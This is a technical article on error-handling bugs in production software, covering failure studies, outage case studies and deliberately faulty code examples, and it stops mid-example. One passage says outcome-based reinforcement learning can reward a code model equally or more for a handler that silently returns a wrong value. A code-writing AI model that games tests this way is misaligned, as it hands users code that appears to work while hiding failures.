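# Error-handling bugs in production software and in AI-written code

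## How programs report and handle errors

Error handling is the part of a program that deals with problems such as a missing file, a dropped network connection, or a database that has stopped responding. In an error-handling bug, the program correctly detects a problem but then handles it badly or ignores it. Researchers have studied these bugs in production software (software that real users depend on) since the 1980s and have traced a large share of the worst outages to them. AI models now write a good deal of production code, and they learned partly from human code that contains the same bugs.

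### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech mixes up. A fault is the initial cause of a problem, such as a bug, broken hardware or a wrong setting. An error is the abnormal state or signal that the fault produces inside the system. A failure is the malfunction that users notice. The usual reference for these terms is a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which defines an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. Many errors never reach users, and a fault can lie dormant for years before it produces an error.

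The Tokyo Stock Exchange outage of 1 October 2020, described in Japan Exchange Group's *Investigation Report* (2020), went through the whole chain from fault to error to failure. The fault was a memory card that failed at about 07:04 in one of the two shared disk devices that held files for the exchange's trading system. In the errors that followed, the device could no longer read or write through the card, and it sent a "panic" message to the second device. The second device should have taken over within 30 seconds but did not. The programs that distribute market data and those that suspend trading needed files on the devices, so they waited for a reply. Engineers forced the switch by hand at 09:26. By then the system had matched orders that the exchange had just told brokers to disregard. The failure was the loss of the whole day's trading, which the exchange called off after consulting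 the brokers.

A second, dormant fault prevented the takeover. One setting controlled what the second device did on receiving a panic message, and it was set to "False". According to the manual the engineers had used, this disabled only the immediate takeover, and an ordinary takeover would still follow 15 seconds after the first device fell silent. The supplier had since changed the device so that, with False, a panic message cancelled the ordinary takeover too, but that manual still described the old behaviour. Fujitsu, which built and maintained the trading system, received a revised manual in November 2019, almost a year before the failure, but did not notice from it that the setting was wrong. Tokyo Stock Exchange's *The Cause of the Recent Failure in arrowhead and Measures Implemented* (2020) reports that engineers changed the setting on 4 October and confirmed that the takeover then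 worked. The exchange had bought a second device because memory cards sometimes fail, but it lost a day of trading because the system responded wrongly to the broken card.

### How a function signals an error

A program consists largely of functions that call other functions. When a function cannot do its job, it has to signal that to its caller, and programming languages offer two main ways to do so.

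The older way to report an error is a return code, a special value that the function returns in place of its normal result. Many C functions, for instance, return -1 and store the details in a variable named `errno`. The caller has to check for the special value. If the programmer forgets the check, the program continues and treats -1 as a real result.

The other way is an exception, a signal that interrupts normal execution and passes up through the calling functions until some code catches it. In Java, according to Dev.java's *What Is an Exception?*, the runtime system (the software that executes the program) looks for a matching handler in the function where the error occurred, then in the function that called it, and so on upward. If it finds none, it ends that thread, and if that was the main thread, the whole program stops. Programmers put the risky statements in a `try` block and the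 handler in a `catch` block, which Python spells `except`. A `finally` block holds statements that run whether or not an exception occurs. A handler is any code that runs when an error is signalled, including the branch after a failed test in the return-code style.

Python's *Errors and Exceptions* explains that an `except` clause matches the class it names and every class derived from it. So `except ConnectionError` catches a few related network problems, while `except Exception` catches nearly everything, including errors the programmer never thought of. A handler like the second is called a broad catch.

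Java adds a rule for some exceptions, called "checked" exceptions. According to Oracle's Java tutorials, a function that might throw a checked exception must either catch it or list it in a `throws` clause, or the code does not compile. The rule cannot ensure that programmers write a good handler. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) built a tool to find empty handlers and ran it on the tool's own source code. It found five, all of which they had written only to make the code compile.

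Go and Rust, two newer languages, return errors as part of a function's ordinary result. A Go function returns the error as an extra value, which the caller tests with `if err != nil`. Griesemer (2025), writing for the Go team, gives a ten-line example in which six lines are error checks. The team has stopped looking for a shorter syntax because no proposal came near a consensus. A Rust function returns a single `Result`, which holds either the value or an error, so the caller must decide what to do about an error before using the value. *Error Handling*, a chapter of the Rust handbook, describes two shortcuts. If there is an error, a question mark passes it up to the caller and `unwrap` stops the program.

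Visible error checks don't guarantee that a program handles errors correctly. *Error Handling* (Cox, 2018), a design document for Go, shows this with a function that copies a file. If the copy fails partway, both the version with exceptions and the version with a check after every call leave a half-written file behind, because the checks only return the error. Cox complains that Go programs have "too much code checking errors and not enough code handling them".

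### What a handler can do

A handler can propagate the error, retry the operation, clean up, substitute a value, only log the error, or stop the program. Some of these combine. Take a function that a shop's checkout page uses to read a price from a database:

```python
def get_price(db, product_id):
    row = db.query("SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", product_id)
    return row["price"]
```

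The checkout code then runs `total = get_price(db, 17) * 3`. If the database is down, `db.query` raises a `ConnectionError` and the `return` line never runs. Since `get_price` has no handler, it propagates the error, which means it passes the error to its caller, the checkout code, instead of dealing with it locally. The total is never computed. A handler further up, responsible for the whole page, can show the customer an apology, and the shop takes no order.

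Propagating an error is a sensible default because the caller usually has more information. *The Rust Programming Language* gives the example of a function that reads a username from a file. If the file is missing, one caller might want to stop, another to use a default name, and another to look the name up elsewhere. The function doesn't have the information needed to choose between them. It helps to add context as the error is passed up, such as which product or database was involved, because a caller five levels higher can do little with "connection refused" alone.

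Retrying makes sense when the cause is likely to pass within moments and when doing the operation twice does no harm. Reading a price twice is harmless. Charging a card twice is not, and a lost reply does not prove that the first charge failed. A bounded retry gives up after a fixed number of attempts:

```python
def get_price(db, product_id, attempts=3):
    for attempt in range(1, attempts + 1):
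        try:
            row = db.query("SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", product_id)
            return row["price"]
        except ConnectionError:
            if attempt == attempts:
                raise
            time.sleep(0.1 * 2 ** attempt)
```

If the connection drops for a tenth of a second, the caller gets no error. If the database is down, the caller gets the same `ConnectionError` as before, after 0.6 seconds of pauses plus the time the three attempts take to fail. The pauses grow to help keep retries from overloading a service that is already failing. In the Amazon Web Services outage of 2011, which Yuan and colleagues discuss, a configuration change sent production traffic onto a network too small for it, and storage nodes began to fail. Nodes looking for replacements kept searching without backing off enough, which added more traffic and helped bring down the service.

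Cleaning up means undoing half-finished work or giving back whatever the function was holding, and a handler that cleans up should nearly always propagate the error afterwards. In Cox's file copy, the correct handler deletes the partial file and then returns the error. For the price lookup, the thing to give back is a database connection borrowed from a shared pool:

```python
conn = pool.acquire()
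try:
    return get_price(conn, product_id)
finally:
    pool.release(conn)
```

The caller still receives the `ConnectionError`. Without the `finally` block, each failed lookup would tie up one connection, and enough failures would leave the shop with none, even once the database had recovered.

Substituting a value is right when the stand-in is good enough for the purpose and the caller can tell that it is a stand-in. Yesterday's price marked with yesterday's date might do for a catalogue page. This version does neither:

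```python
def get_price(db, product_id):
    try:
        row = db.query("SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", product_id)
        return row["price"]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

This is a silent fallback, a default value returned after an error without telling the caller. When the database is down, the caller gets 0, the total is 0, and the shop ships three items for free without anything crashing. The checkout code cannot treat 0 as an error, because some products, such as free samples, may really cost 0. The broad catch makes the problem worse. If a programmer misspells the column name, Python raises a `KeyError`, the handler catches that too, and every product is free even when the database is working.

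A handler can also write the error to a log and do nothing else. Suppose the last two lines of the function above were these:

```python
    except ConnectionError as err:
        log.warning("price lookup failed: %s", err)
```

This is a swallowed error, one that the handler discards or only logs, so callers cannot tell that anything went wrong. A Python function that ends without a `return` returns the empty value `None`. The checkout code multiplies `None` by 3 and crashes with a type error, even though that line is correct, and whoever investigates has to find the warning in the log to learn that the database was down. This is the better of the two outcomes because the crash stops the order.

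Logging an error and continuing is fine when nobody needs the result any more. Yuan and colleagues told their tool to ignore exceptions from methods that shut down or close things, reasoning that the system is going away anyway. But some cleanup errors still need handling. Cox treats a failure to close a newly written file as a failed copy. In HBase, a distributed database, Yuan's tool found a handler that logged "Can't release lock" and continued, which could leave every server that needed the table waiting forever.

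HBase's developers fixed that bug by cleaning up and aborting the server that could not release its lock. A program should stop when its state is no longer reliable and continuing would do more damage than stopping. The handbook for Rust similarly advises stopping when something has broken an assumption that the rest of the code relies on, and returning an error when the problem is one to expect now and then. For example, a shop program should stop at once if it starts up with no database address configured, but it should not stop over one failed price lookup, because that would disrupt every customer instead of one.

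### Why error paths rarely run

As long as the database is up, every version of `get_price` above returns the same price. The versions differ only in the error path, the statements that a program executes after an error. A test that uses a working database never reaches the `except` lines, so even the version that gives goods away during an outage passes.

The engineers in Tokyo tested their takeover by cutting the heartbeat messages between the two devices. The second device took over, so they concluded that the design worked. They never made a device itself fail, and in that case the panic message came first. Google had a comparable problem in June 2025, according to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes. On 29 May it had added new quota checks to a service called Service Control and released them region by region, which usually catches bad code early. But the new code ran only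 after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release. On 12 June somebody made such a change with some fields left blank by mistake. The change reached every region within seconds, and because the code didn't handle blank fields, the service crashed repeatedly around the world.

Programmers also neglect error handling because they believe the error cannot happen. Yuan and colleagues found an empty handler in HBase with the comment "Will never happen". The code built a time range from a timestamp to that timestamp plus one, and the constructor raised an exception if the end came before the start. This happens when the timestamp is the largest number the variable can hold, because adding one wraps around to a negative number. The developers fixed the bug. Sometimes the programmer does not know what would trigger the exception, as in the comment "Why this can happen?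 Ask God not me." from CloudStack, a system for running cloud services.

### How code models learn

Many AI models that write code work as coding agents, which edit a codebase, run commands and submit changes with little supervision, often as pull requests (proposed changes that someone reviews before merging them). A model that writes code typically learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection that includes a great deal of public code, some of it with empty error handlers. Its developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many programming tasks, an automatic checker runs tests on each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. A training signal that depends only on the final result, usually whether the tests pass, is called an outcome reward. Unless a test makes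 the database unavailable, the outcome reward is the same for the `get_price` that propagates the error and the one that returns 0, and it may even be higher for the second.

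## How much production damage comes from error handling

The usual evidence that bad error handling does serious damage is a study by Yuan and colleagues of 198 failures in five widely used distributed systems (systems that run on many machines at once). They found wrong handling of errors behind 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures, or 92%. People often misquote this as 92% of all failures, but the share across the whole sample was about 41%. Later studies of cloud systems have mostly found lower figures, partly because they count different things.

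### The 2014 study of 198 failures

Of the five systems, Cassandra and HBase are databases, HDFS is a file system, Hadoop MapReduce runs data-processing jobs, and Redis keeps data in memory for quick access. Yuan and colleagues used the tickets that users and developers file in each project's issue tracker, keeping those from 2010 onwards with a priority of Major, Critical or Blocker. They dropped any ticket whose reporter was also the developer responsible for the fix, as a rough way to remove problems found only in testing. From 17,216 reported failures, they picked about 40 per system at random. Two people separately read each ticket, along with the developers' discussion, the logs, the code and the patch, and then agreed on a classification. The team also reproduced 73 of the failures.

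They called a failure catastrophic if it stopped all or most users from using the system normally, through a cluster-wide outage, a hung cluster, or the loss of all or most user data. Of the 198 failures, 48 qualified. Users lost data or stood to lose it in 19 of these, the system stopped unexpectedly in 17, and it hung in 9. The other three were two severe slowdowns and one wrong result. These failures should have been hard to cause, because four of the systems can elect a new master machine when the old one dies, and Cassandra has no master at all.

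In 44 of the 48, some initial fault first produced an error that the software explicitly signalled and that didn't have to be fatal. The code that dealt with the error then got it wrong. The paper gives percentages, which convert to these counts:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 12 |
| A broad catch shut down the whole cluster | 4 |
| The handler contained a "TODO" where the real work should have been | 1 |
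| A system-specific mistake that running the handler once would have exposed | 11 |
| A complex bug in the handling logic | 16 |
| Error handling was not at fault | 4 |

One of the 12 ignored errors lost data in HBase. HBase divides a table into regions and splits a region in two when it grows past a threshold. The code removed the old region's record from META, the table that lists the regions, and then had to create the two new ones. A flaky file system made the split raise a `NullPointerException`. The handler looked roughly like this, with the later fix as its last line:

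```java
try {
    split(..);
} catch (Exception ex) {
    LOG.error("split failed..");
    retry_split();   // added by the fix
}
```

Without that last line, HBase logged the message and continued. The old region was gone from META, the new ones did not exist, and users could no longer reach the data. A brief file system fault had caused a permanent loss that a retry at that point would have prevented.

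The HDFS shutdown had the opposite problem. HDFS stores file contents on many machines called datanodes, which register with a central machine called the namenode. The developers wanted a datanode with the wrong software version to exit, so they called `System.exit(-1)` in a handler around registration. They meant to handle only `IncorrectVersionException`, but the handler caught `Throwable`, which covers every Java exception and error. When a glitch in the namenode made registration raise a `RemoteException`, every datanode in the cluster exited. The developers fixed this by catching `RemoteException` separately and retrying. Yuan and colleagues still consider the code bad practice, because the remaining `Throwable` handler may catch other unforeseen exceptions as the code changes.

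The single "TODO" was in MapReduce. When the machine that manages resources restarted, which was rare, the handler logged that it was shutting down and did no cleanup. One user reported having to log in to each of 4,000 machines to kill leftover processes.

The 11 system-specific mistakes are harder to spot in the code but no harder to trigger once the handler runs. In one, HBase's master reassigned a region because a server had died, and a rare sequence of events then led to an exception for a region that was already open. The handler aborted, which took down the cluster. It would have done so every time it ran, so any test that reached it would have exposed the bug.

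In the paper's example of the 16 complex bugs, an HDFS client with corrupted memory reported almost every block it read as damaged. The namenode accepted these reports and marked healthy blocks as unrecoverable for every user. The handler made sense for ordinary disk corruption, but its developers hadn't considered that the client itself might be faulty.

Error handling worked in the other four catastrophic failures. In three, servers sent fatal exceptions by mistake and the clients terminated, as they were supposed to. In the fourth, a bug switched off the caching of network name lookups, and the system slowed drastically.

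In all but one of the cases, the developers had checked for the error but written a faulty handler. The remaining case was an unchecked system call in Redis. The researchers suspect that missing checks were rare partly because Java has checked exceptions and partly because people who build distributed systems expect errors.

### What the 92% does and doesn't show

Yuan and colleagues also report that wrong handling was involved in 25% of the 150 non-catastrophic failures, which is 37 or 38 of them. That is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

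| | Catastrophic | Not catastrophic | Share catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong error handling | 44 | about 38 | about 54% |
| Everything else | 4 | about 112 | about 3% |
| All failures | 48 | 150 | 24% |

Mishandled errors were therefore involved in about 82 of the 198 failures, or 41%. The last column is arguably more useful than the 92%. About half of the sampled failures that involved a mishandled error became catastrophic, compared with about 3% of the rest.

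The sample contains only problems that users noticed and developers took seriously, so the "half" is not the chance that a given bad handler will bring down a system. Nobody filed a ticket when a handler worked, and probably nobody did when a bad handler's error never came up or did little harm. HDFS alone had 2,652 catch blocks, and we can't tell from the study how many were bad but harmless.

The numbers are also small. A 95% confidence interval for 44 out of 48 runs from about 80% to 97%, so "the large majority" is safe and "92%" is more precise than the data. The individual rows are much shakier: 12 out of 48 has an interval of about 15% to 39%. (The paper's own margin of error, 6.9%, is for the full sample of 198.)

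HBase is another concern because it supplied 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures. More than half of the HBase failures in the sample were catastrophic, compared with 2 of 40 for Cassandra. But even if all four catastrophic failures with correct error handling came from the other systems, wrong handling would still account for 23 of those systems' 27 catastrophic failures, or 85%. The breakdown of the 44 failures caused by wrong handling into ignored errors, broad catches and other mistakes may depend much more on HBase.

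Cassandra's developers mostly propagated exceptions up to functions at the top of the call chain and handled them there. Cassandra had the fewest catastrophic failures in the sample, and Aspirator, the study's tool for finding bad handlers, found fewer bugs per handler in it than in any other system scanned. The coding style may have helped, but Cassandra also has no master machine to lose, which alone might explain its low number of catastrophic failures.

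A more basic objection is that nearly all the code in a distributed system can be reached from some error handler, so nearly any bug could be counted as an error-handling bug. The paper acknowledges this but responds that many of the bugs are visible in the handler alone, which is true of the 17 failures in the first three rows of the table. The next 11 also need little interpretation, because the handler failed whenever it ran. Excluding all 16 complex bugs as matters of system design lowers the share from 92% to 58%, which is a fair lower figure for how much careful handler-writing could prevent.

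Yuan, Luo and colleagues provide a public page for the data set, *An Analysis of Production Failures in Distributed Data-intensive Systems*, with a report on each failure, so anyone can check how it was classified.

An earlier study by Sullivan and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction. According to Yuan and colleagues, Sullivan's team attributed 21% of all failures in IBM's MVS operating system between 1986 and 1989, and 36% of high-impact failures, to incorrect error recovery.

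### Two studies of bug trackers

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2014), in *What Bugs Live in the Cloud?*, studied many more tickets from mostly the same projects. They collected all 21,399 issues filed in six systems' trackers from 2011 to the start of 2014 and kept the 3,655 that were real problems affecting deployments. The systems were MapReduce, HDFS, HBase and Cassandra again, plus ZooKeeper, which coordinates other systems, and Flume, which moves streams of data. Error handling made up 18% of the software bugs. Only bugs in the logic specific to each system were more common, at 29%.

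The share here is 18%, compared with 41% for all failures in the 2014 sample. Some of the gap exists because these issues include performance improvements and other work that no user would report as a failure.

Gunawi and colleagues identified 139 "killer bugs", which hit several machines at once or the whole cluster. Of the 143 software-bug labels they gave these issues, 28 (about 20%) were for error handling. That share is hard to reconcile with the idea that error handling turns small problems into disasters, because we would then expect it to be heavily over-represented among killer bugs.

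The labels probably understate the damage from error handling. Gunawi and colleagues sort bugs by type, while Yuan's group traced each failure from the first fault to the outage and checked whether a handler had made it worse. Many of the killer-bug descriptions involve failed recovery. In one pattern, seen three times in HBase, a server crashed because it mishandled a corrupt file. HBase moved its work to another server, which read the same file with the same code and crashed too, and this continued until no servers were left. In another pattern, the code for switching to a backup was broken. Under Yuan's method, many of these would count as wrong error handling, whatever label the first bug carried. Even so, many bugs would have to be relabelled to raise the share from 20% to 92%, and I know of no published attempt to run both methods on the same tickets.

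Gunawi and colleagues also noticed that these systems tend to keep running at the expense of correctness, sometimes continuing even after they detect corrupt or inconsistent data. When Cassandra synchronised two data centres, for example, its compression step failed on some records. The code caught the error and let the operation finish, so the two data centres silently held different data. Gunawi and colleagues guess that this happens because downtime looks worse to customers than silent errors, since people judge a service by its published uptime.

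*Understanding Exception-Related Bugs in Large-Scale Cloud Systems* (2019) covers only exceptions. Chen, Dou and colleagues searched the bug trackers of six Java systems for fixed bugs whose text mentioned exceptions, and found 4,802. They read by hand the 1,561 that had a full stack trace (the list of function calls in progress when the exception occurred) and a fix in the main Java code. In 210 of these, the code had created, thrown, caught or handled an exception incorrectly. HBase accounted for 92 of the 210, or 44%, almost exactly its share of the catastrophic failures Yuan studied.

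Because all 210 are exception bugs, the study can't show what fraction of all failures they cause. It does show how bad a typical one is:

| Symptom | Bugs out of 210 |
|---|---|
| An operation failed, with no other symptom | 51 |
| A machine went down | 48 |
| An error message was wrong or misleading | 44 |
| Data loss or possible data loss | 31 |
| Something hung or slowed down | 26 |
| A resource leaked or ran out | 10 |

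Most of these are a good deal milder than a cluster-wide outage. Chen and colleagues say developers considered 82% of the bugs severe, but they count everything marked Major or higher, and that is a low bar. Gunawi's group found that developers in these projects mark plenty of routine maintenance as Major too. Only 63 of the 210, or 30%, were Critical or Blocker. (Yuan's sample used the same threshold of Major, so its non-catastrophic failures may include some fairly ordinary problems.)

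Some of the bugs are simple, though. In YARN, which divides a cluster's machines among jobs, a worker aborted because a brief network problem kept it from registering with the manager, and adding a retry was enough to fix it.

### Incidents inside companies

Bug trackers record bugs in software that other people run. The companies that run cloud services see the incidents themselves, and they publish less.

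*What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2019) draws on incident records from Microsoft Azure. According to a blog summary of the paper, software bugs caused 112 high-severity incidents between March and September 2018, around 40% of all such incidents. Of the 112, 31% involved detecting or handling errors, the largest category the summary lists. That is about 35 incidents, or roughly 12% of all high-severity incidents in the period.

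Even the 31% includes different kinds of problems. In 43% of those cases, a component failed and reported an error that the rest of the system could not handle, which is the kind of case Yuan's group counted. In 29%, a component hung and the system did not detect it. In 17%, data was corrupted and no code existed to detect it. A better handler would not have helped in the last two kinds of cases, because the error went undetected and no handler ran.

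Where handlers did contribute at Azure, they ignored the error 35% of the time, over-reacted 35% of the time, and had bugs of their own, such as infinite loops, in the other 30%. Among the simple mistakes in Yuan's sample, ignored errors outnumbered cluster-wide aborts by three to one. Fixing swallowed errors by making handlers stop the program can replace data loss like HBase's with a shutdown like HDFS's.

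Azure's tests already included injected restarts and random faults, so these are the bugs those tests missed. They may well differ from the bugs in a codebase with weaker testing.

Broader studies tend to classify incidents by their initial cause, so they show little about the role of error handling. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* covers hundreds of severe incidents in one large Microsoft service. Slides about that paper, *How to fight production incidents* (2023), identify the service as Microsoft Teams and attribute 27% of the incidents to code bugs, 12.5% to configuration bugs, and the remaining 60% to problems with infrastructure, deployment and other services. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a set of 950 public incident reports from five cloud systems, includes configuration errors, service dependencies, cascading failures, resource exhaustion, software bugs and infrastructure problems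 among its categories. A badly handled error could have contributed to incidents in any of these categories. For example, when a database failure takes down a service that depends on it, "service dependency" is an accurate label, but it doesn't show whether better error handling could have kept the service running.

*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) covers 597 unplanned outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015, drawing on 1,247 news stories and company reports. Of these outages, 355 had no published cause. Among the identified causes, the most common were upgrades (16%), network problems (15%) and bugs (15%).

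Nearly all these services had spare machines, spare power and spare copies of data, but they went down anyway. The study concludes that spares help only if the system detects the failure, the code that switches to the backup runs correctly, and the backup works. For each step, it gives examples of outages where that step failed, but it doesn't count them, so it supports the idea that recovery code matters without measuring how much.

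### What the handler did in some known outages

Recovery that adds load is one of the patterns Gunawi and colleagues describe most often. In one outage, an operator made a valid change to a configuration setting, but every client machine rejected the new value as invalid and queried the database again. The simultaneous queries overwhelmed the database, which had been working normally until then. Its replies failed, and the clients responded to those failures by continuing to query it.

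In another case, a load balancer responded to heavy traffic by turning on its attack protection, which sent some visitors to a CAPTCHA. This caused client programs to retry, adding more traffic. The 2011 Amazon outage followed the same pattern.

Facebook was once down for about two and a half hours, its worst outage in more than four years at the time. The company blamed the outage's severity on "an unfortunate handling of an error condition", in an account quoted by Yuan and colleagues.

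The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 fits the pattern less neatly. Yuan's group might well have left it out of their 44 cases, because the code never signalled a non-fatal error that a handler could get wrong. In the 2020 Tokyo outage, the failed disk device did signal its error, and the second device responded wrongly.

The fault in each case was one operators see all the time, such as a dead memory card, a bad value in a policy or a setting that looked wrong. But outages become famous because they are severe, and the many times a memory card died and the spare took over did not make the news.

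### Starting from the bug instead of the failure

Every study so far starts from failures and works backwards, which has two drawbacks. First, after an outage, investigators can nearly always point to a handler that could have stopped it, but it is much harder to say whether a sensible developer should have foreseen the failure. Second, each study is limited by its records. Problems that nobody noticed have no tickets, and outage reports often leave out the cause. The Teams study dropped about 35% of its incidents because their written reviews were incomplete.

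Studies are especially likely to miss swallowed errors. Chen and colleagues required a full stack trace in every report, and a handler that discards an exception without logging it usually leaves none. The resulting failure may surface much later in a different part of the system, as a wrong number or a missing file. The share of silent errors could therefore be higher than any of these studies suggest.

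Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2019), in *How Bad Can a Bug Get?*, avoided the problem by deliberately adding bugs to OpenStack, an open-source system of more than nine million lines of code that companies use to run clouds. They read 179 reports of critical bugs, kept the 113 that met their criteria, and chose the five most common types: a call with a wrong value, a call with a missing parameter, a missing call, a wrong return value and a missing exception handler. A tool then inserted bugs of these types into OpenStack's Python code, each with a switch to turn it on or off.

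Each of the 911 experiments had two rounds. In the first, the researchers turned the bug on and ran an automatic workload that created virtual machines, attached storage to them and connected them to a network. In the second, they turned the bug off and ran the same workload again to see whether any damage remained.

In 55.8% of the experiments, OpenStack did not stop cleanly when something went wrong, but carried on and left things in an inconsistent state, such as a virtual machine that never became active or a storage volume that was not attached. The user never received an error in 31.3% of those cases, or about one experiment in six. In the others, the error arrived more than two minutes late on average. In 8.5% of the experiments, the logs showed no sign of the failure either.

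In 37.5% of the failures, the damage also spread from one OpenStack component to others. In about two thirds of those, the component that finally reported a problem was not the one with the bug, so an engineer who started from the error message would have started in the wrong place. In 7.5% of the failures, OpenStack was still broken after the researchers had turned the bug off, cleaned up and started again with fresh resources. It worked again only after a full restart and a database restore from backup.

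These figures come from one system, OpenStack, and five kinds of bug that the researchers inserted into the code. They didn't break any disks or networks, and the figures don't show how often such bugs occur in practice. Because the researchers chose the bugs in advance, the sample also covers cases that OpenStack handled properly, which the other studies could not include.

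## The recurring mistakes in handlers and how common they are in human code

Programmers tend to make the same few mistakes in error handling: they ignore a return code, swallow an error, catch too much, lose the original cause, skip the clean-up, return a made-up value or retry badly. Yuan and colleagues' simplest cases (ignored errors, broad catches and unfinished "TODO" handlers) cover only some of these. Researchers have counted how often several of the others occur, mostly in mature open-source projects.

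### Unchecked return codes

```c
write(fd, record, length);
close(fd);
printf("Record saved\n");
```

If the disk is full, `write` returns -1, but a program that ignores this value can still tell the user "Record saved". Tian and Ray (2017), in *Automatically Diagnosing and Repairing Error Handling Bugs in C*, point out that C often gives programmers no built-in way to handle errors. Programmers therefore write the same tedious checks repeatedly by hand, and get some of them wrong.

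*EIO* (Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues, 2008), published six years before the group's study of cloud bugs, measured how often this happens in Linux. The researchers built a tool that follows 34 common error codes from the function that produces each one to the function where it stops. They ran it on all the file systems and three major groups of storage drivers in Linux 2.6. In 1,153 (13%) of the 9,022 calls that could pass on one of these codes, the calling code didn't store it. That count excludes 39 false alarms, where the program caught the same error by another check.

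The 13% excludes errors that a programmer tested and then swallowed, because any `if` that mentioned the stored error counted as handling it, even if the branch did nothing. Programmers stored the error code and then never checked it in only five cases.

Linux dropped 4.3% of errors from read operations and 19.6% from write operations. The dropped read errors all came from fetching data before it was needed, and losing them does little harm because the system can read the data again later. Dropped write errors are more serious. Gunawi and colleagues deliberately made disk writes fail in a few cases. Linux repairs some file systems after a crash by replaying a journal, a log of recent changes, and the function that does this ignored failed writes. The server for NFS, which shares files over a network, ignored the results of all three operations it used to get data safely onto disk, so a client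 that asked for its data to be saved would never learn that the save had failed.

Programmers probably dropped most of these error codes knowingly, since about three quarters of them came from functions whose errors most callers ignored. The researchers suspect that the programmers often had no way to recover. For example, the ext3 file system ignored failed writes while moving changes out of its journal because it had no way to handle them.

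*Error Propagation Analysis for File Systems* (Rubio González, Gunawi and colleagues, 2009) extended the search to error codes that a program stores and then overwrites, or that are lost when the variable holding them goes out of scope.

### Swallowed errors and lost causes

```python
for order in orders:
    try:
        send_invoice(order)
    except MailError:
        pass
```

This job finishes normally every night. Some customers never receive an invoice, and nothing records which ones.

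*Two Papers on Errors* (Wilson, 2021) reviews Barbosa's 2014 classification of mishandled exceptions, which groups swallowed exceptions with other mistakes that lose information. These include uninformative or wrong messages, missing log entries, and exceptions that hide other exceptions. Programmers often swallow an exception just to silence the compiler.

Information can also disappear when a handler does pass the error on:

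```java
try {
    return readConfig(path);
} catch (IOException e) {
    throw new StartupException("could not start");
}
```

The caller learns that startup failed, but not whether the cause was a missing file or a failed disk. Passing `e` as a second argument would normally keep the original exception attached. Python attaches it automatically unless the programmer turns this off.

A handler can hide the original error by crashing. Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, found an HDFS handler for network errors that logged the program's current state. If the connection failed very early, some of the objects it tried to log didn't exist yet, so the handler failed with a `NullPointerException`. An engineer who saw that exception would first look for a programming mistake, although the original problem was a dropped connection.

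Keeping the cause attached helps only if the next handler checks it. One Hadoop function correctly gave up when the user lacked permission, which Hadoop signals with an `AccessControlException`. But other parts of Hadoop wrapped that exception inside a more general one, and the function retried whenever it caught the general one. The developers fixed this by checking the exception inside the wrapper.

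### Broad catches

This code, simplified from the data warehouse system Hive, runs tasks from a queue and puts failed ones back:

```java
try {
    task.execute();
} catch (Exception e) {
    taskQueue.add(task);
}
```

When a user cancelled a task, the handler treated the cancellation as a failure and queued the task again. A similar bug in the search engine Elasticsearch made a cancelled job keep trying to write its results indefinitely.

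A catch can be broad without naming `Exception`. Hadoop had a policy of retrying every `IOException`, a type associated with network and disk problems. `AccessControlException` is a subclass of `IOException`, so Hadoop also retried requests that it would never allow. How much a handler catches depends on the library's class hierarchy, and a search for `catch (Exception e)` won't find cases like this.

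### Silent fallbacks

```python
def is_blocked(user):
    try:
        return blocklist.contains(user)
    except TimeoutError:
        return False
```

Whenever the blocklist service is slow, banned users can log in. Returning `True` instead would lock everyone out. Either policy might be right for a particular site, but the login code has no control over which one applies.

Silent fallbacks are hard to count automatically because they consist of an error, a handler and an ordinary return value, which gives a tool nothing to flag. The Linux scan would have missed a function that tested for an error and then returned 0.

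### Missing clean-up

Weimer (2006), in *Exception-Handling Bugs in Java and a Language Extension to Avoid Them*, takes an example of missing clean-up from Ohioedge, a customer-management program. In simplified form it looks like this:

```java
try {
    conn = openConnection();
    stmt = conn.prepareStatement(query);
    rows = stmt.executeQuery();
    showResults(rows);
    rows.close();
    stmt.close();
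} finally {
    try { conn.close(); } catch (Exception e) { }
}
```

The programmer clearly thought about errors, since the `finally` block closes the connection whatever happens. But if `showResults` fails, the program skips the next two lines and leaves the statement and its results open.

Moving those two lines into the `finally` block isn't enough. If closing `rows` fails, the program never closes the other two resources. If the connection opens but the query fails, `rows` doesn't exist, and trying to close it raises a new error. A correct version in the Java of the time needed either extra run-time checks or one nested `try`-`finally` for each resource, and methods commonly used three to five resources at once. Java has since gained a shorter form that closes resources automatically, as Python's `with` does, so these mistakes are easier to avoid in newer code.

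Weimer used a tool that follows every path through each method, assuming that any call may succeed or throw one of its declared exceptions. The tool reports paths that end with a resource still open. In 27 Java programs totalling 3.9 million lines, it found 1,251 methods with this mistake, and Weimer confirmed each report by hand. The filters that removed false alarms also hid about ten real bugs for every hundred reported. On more than half of the faulty paths, the program caught the exception but still leaked the resource.

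*Finding and Preventing Run-Time Error Handling Mistakes* (Weimer and Necula, 2004) introduced a method for finding these mistakes. *Exceptional situations and program reliability* (2008) reported more than 1,300 of them in over five million lines of code.

The average is about one bad method per 3,000 lines, but the rate varies widely between projects. Hibernate, a library for storing Java objects in databases, had 106 bad methods in 57,000 lines. The programming tool Eclipse had 126 in 1.6 million lines, less than a twentieth of Hibernate's rate.

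The same mistake turned up recently in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests on to AI companies' models. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, traced it through the project's public bug reports. The gateway limits how many requests each key can have in progress, and it keeps the count in Redis. The pattern amounts to this:

```python
redis.incr("in_flight")
reply = call_provider(request)
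redis.decr("in_flight")
```

If the AI provider times out, the exception skips the last line, so the count stays one too high. After enough provider errors, the count reaches the limit and the gateway rejects every new request for that key, even though none is in progress. Pandey and Singh recommend lowering the count in a `finally` block or giving it an expiry time.

### Faulty retries

```python
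while True:
    try:
        return charge_card(order)
    except Exception:
        pass
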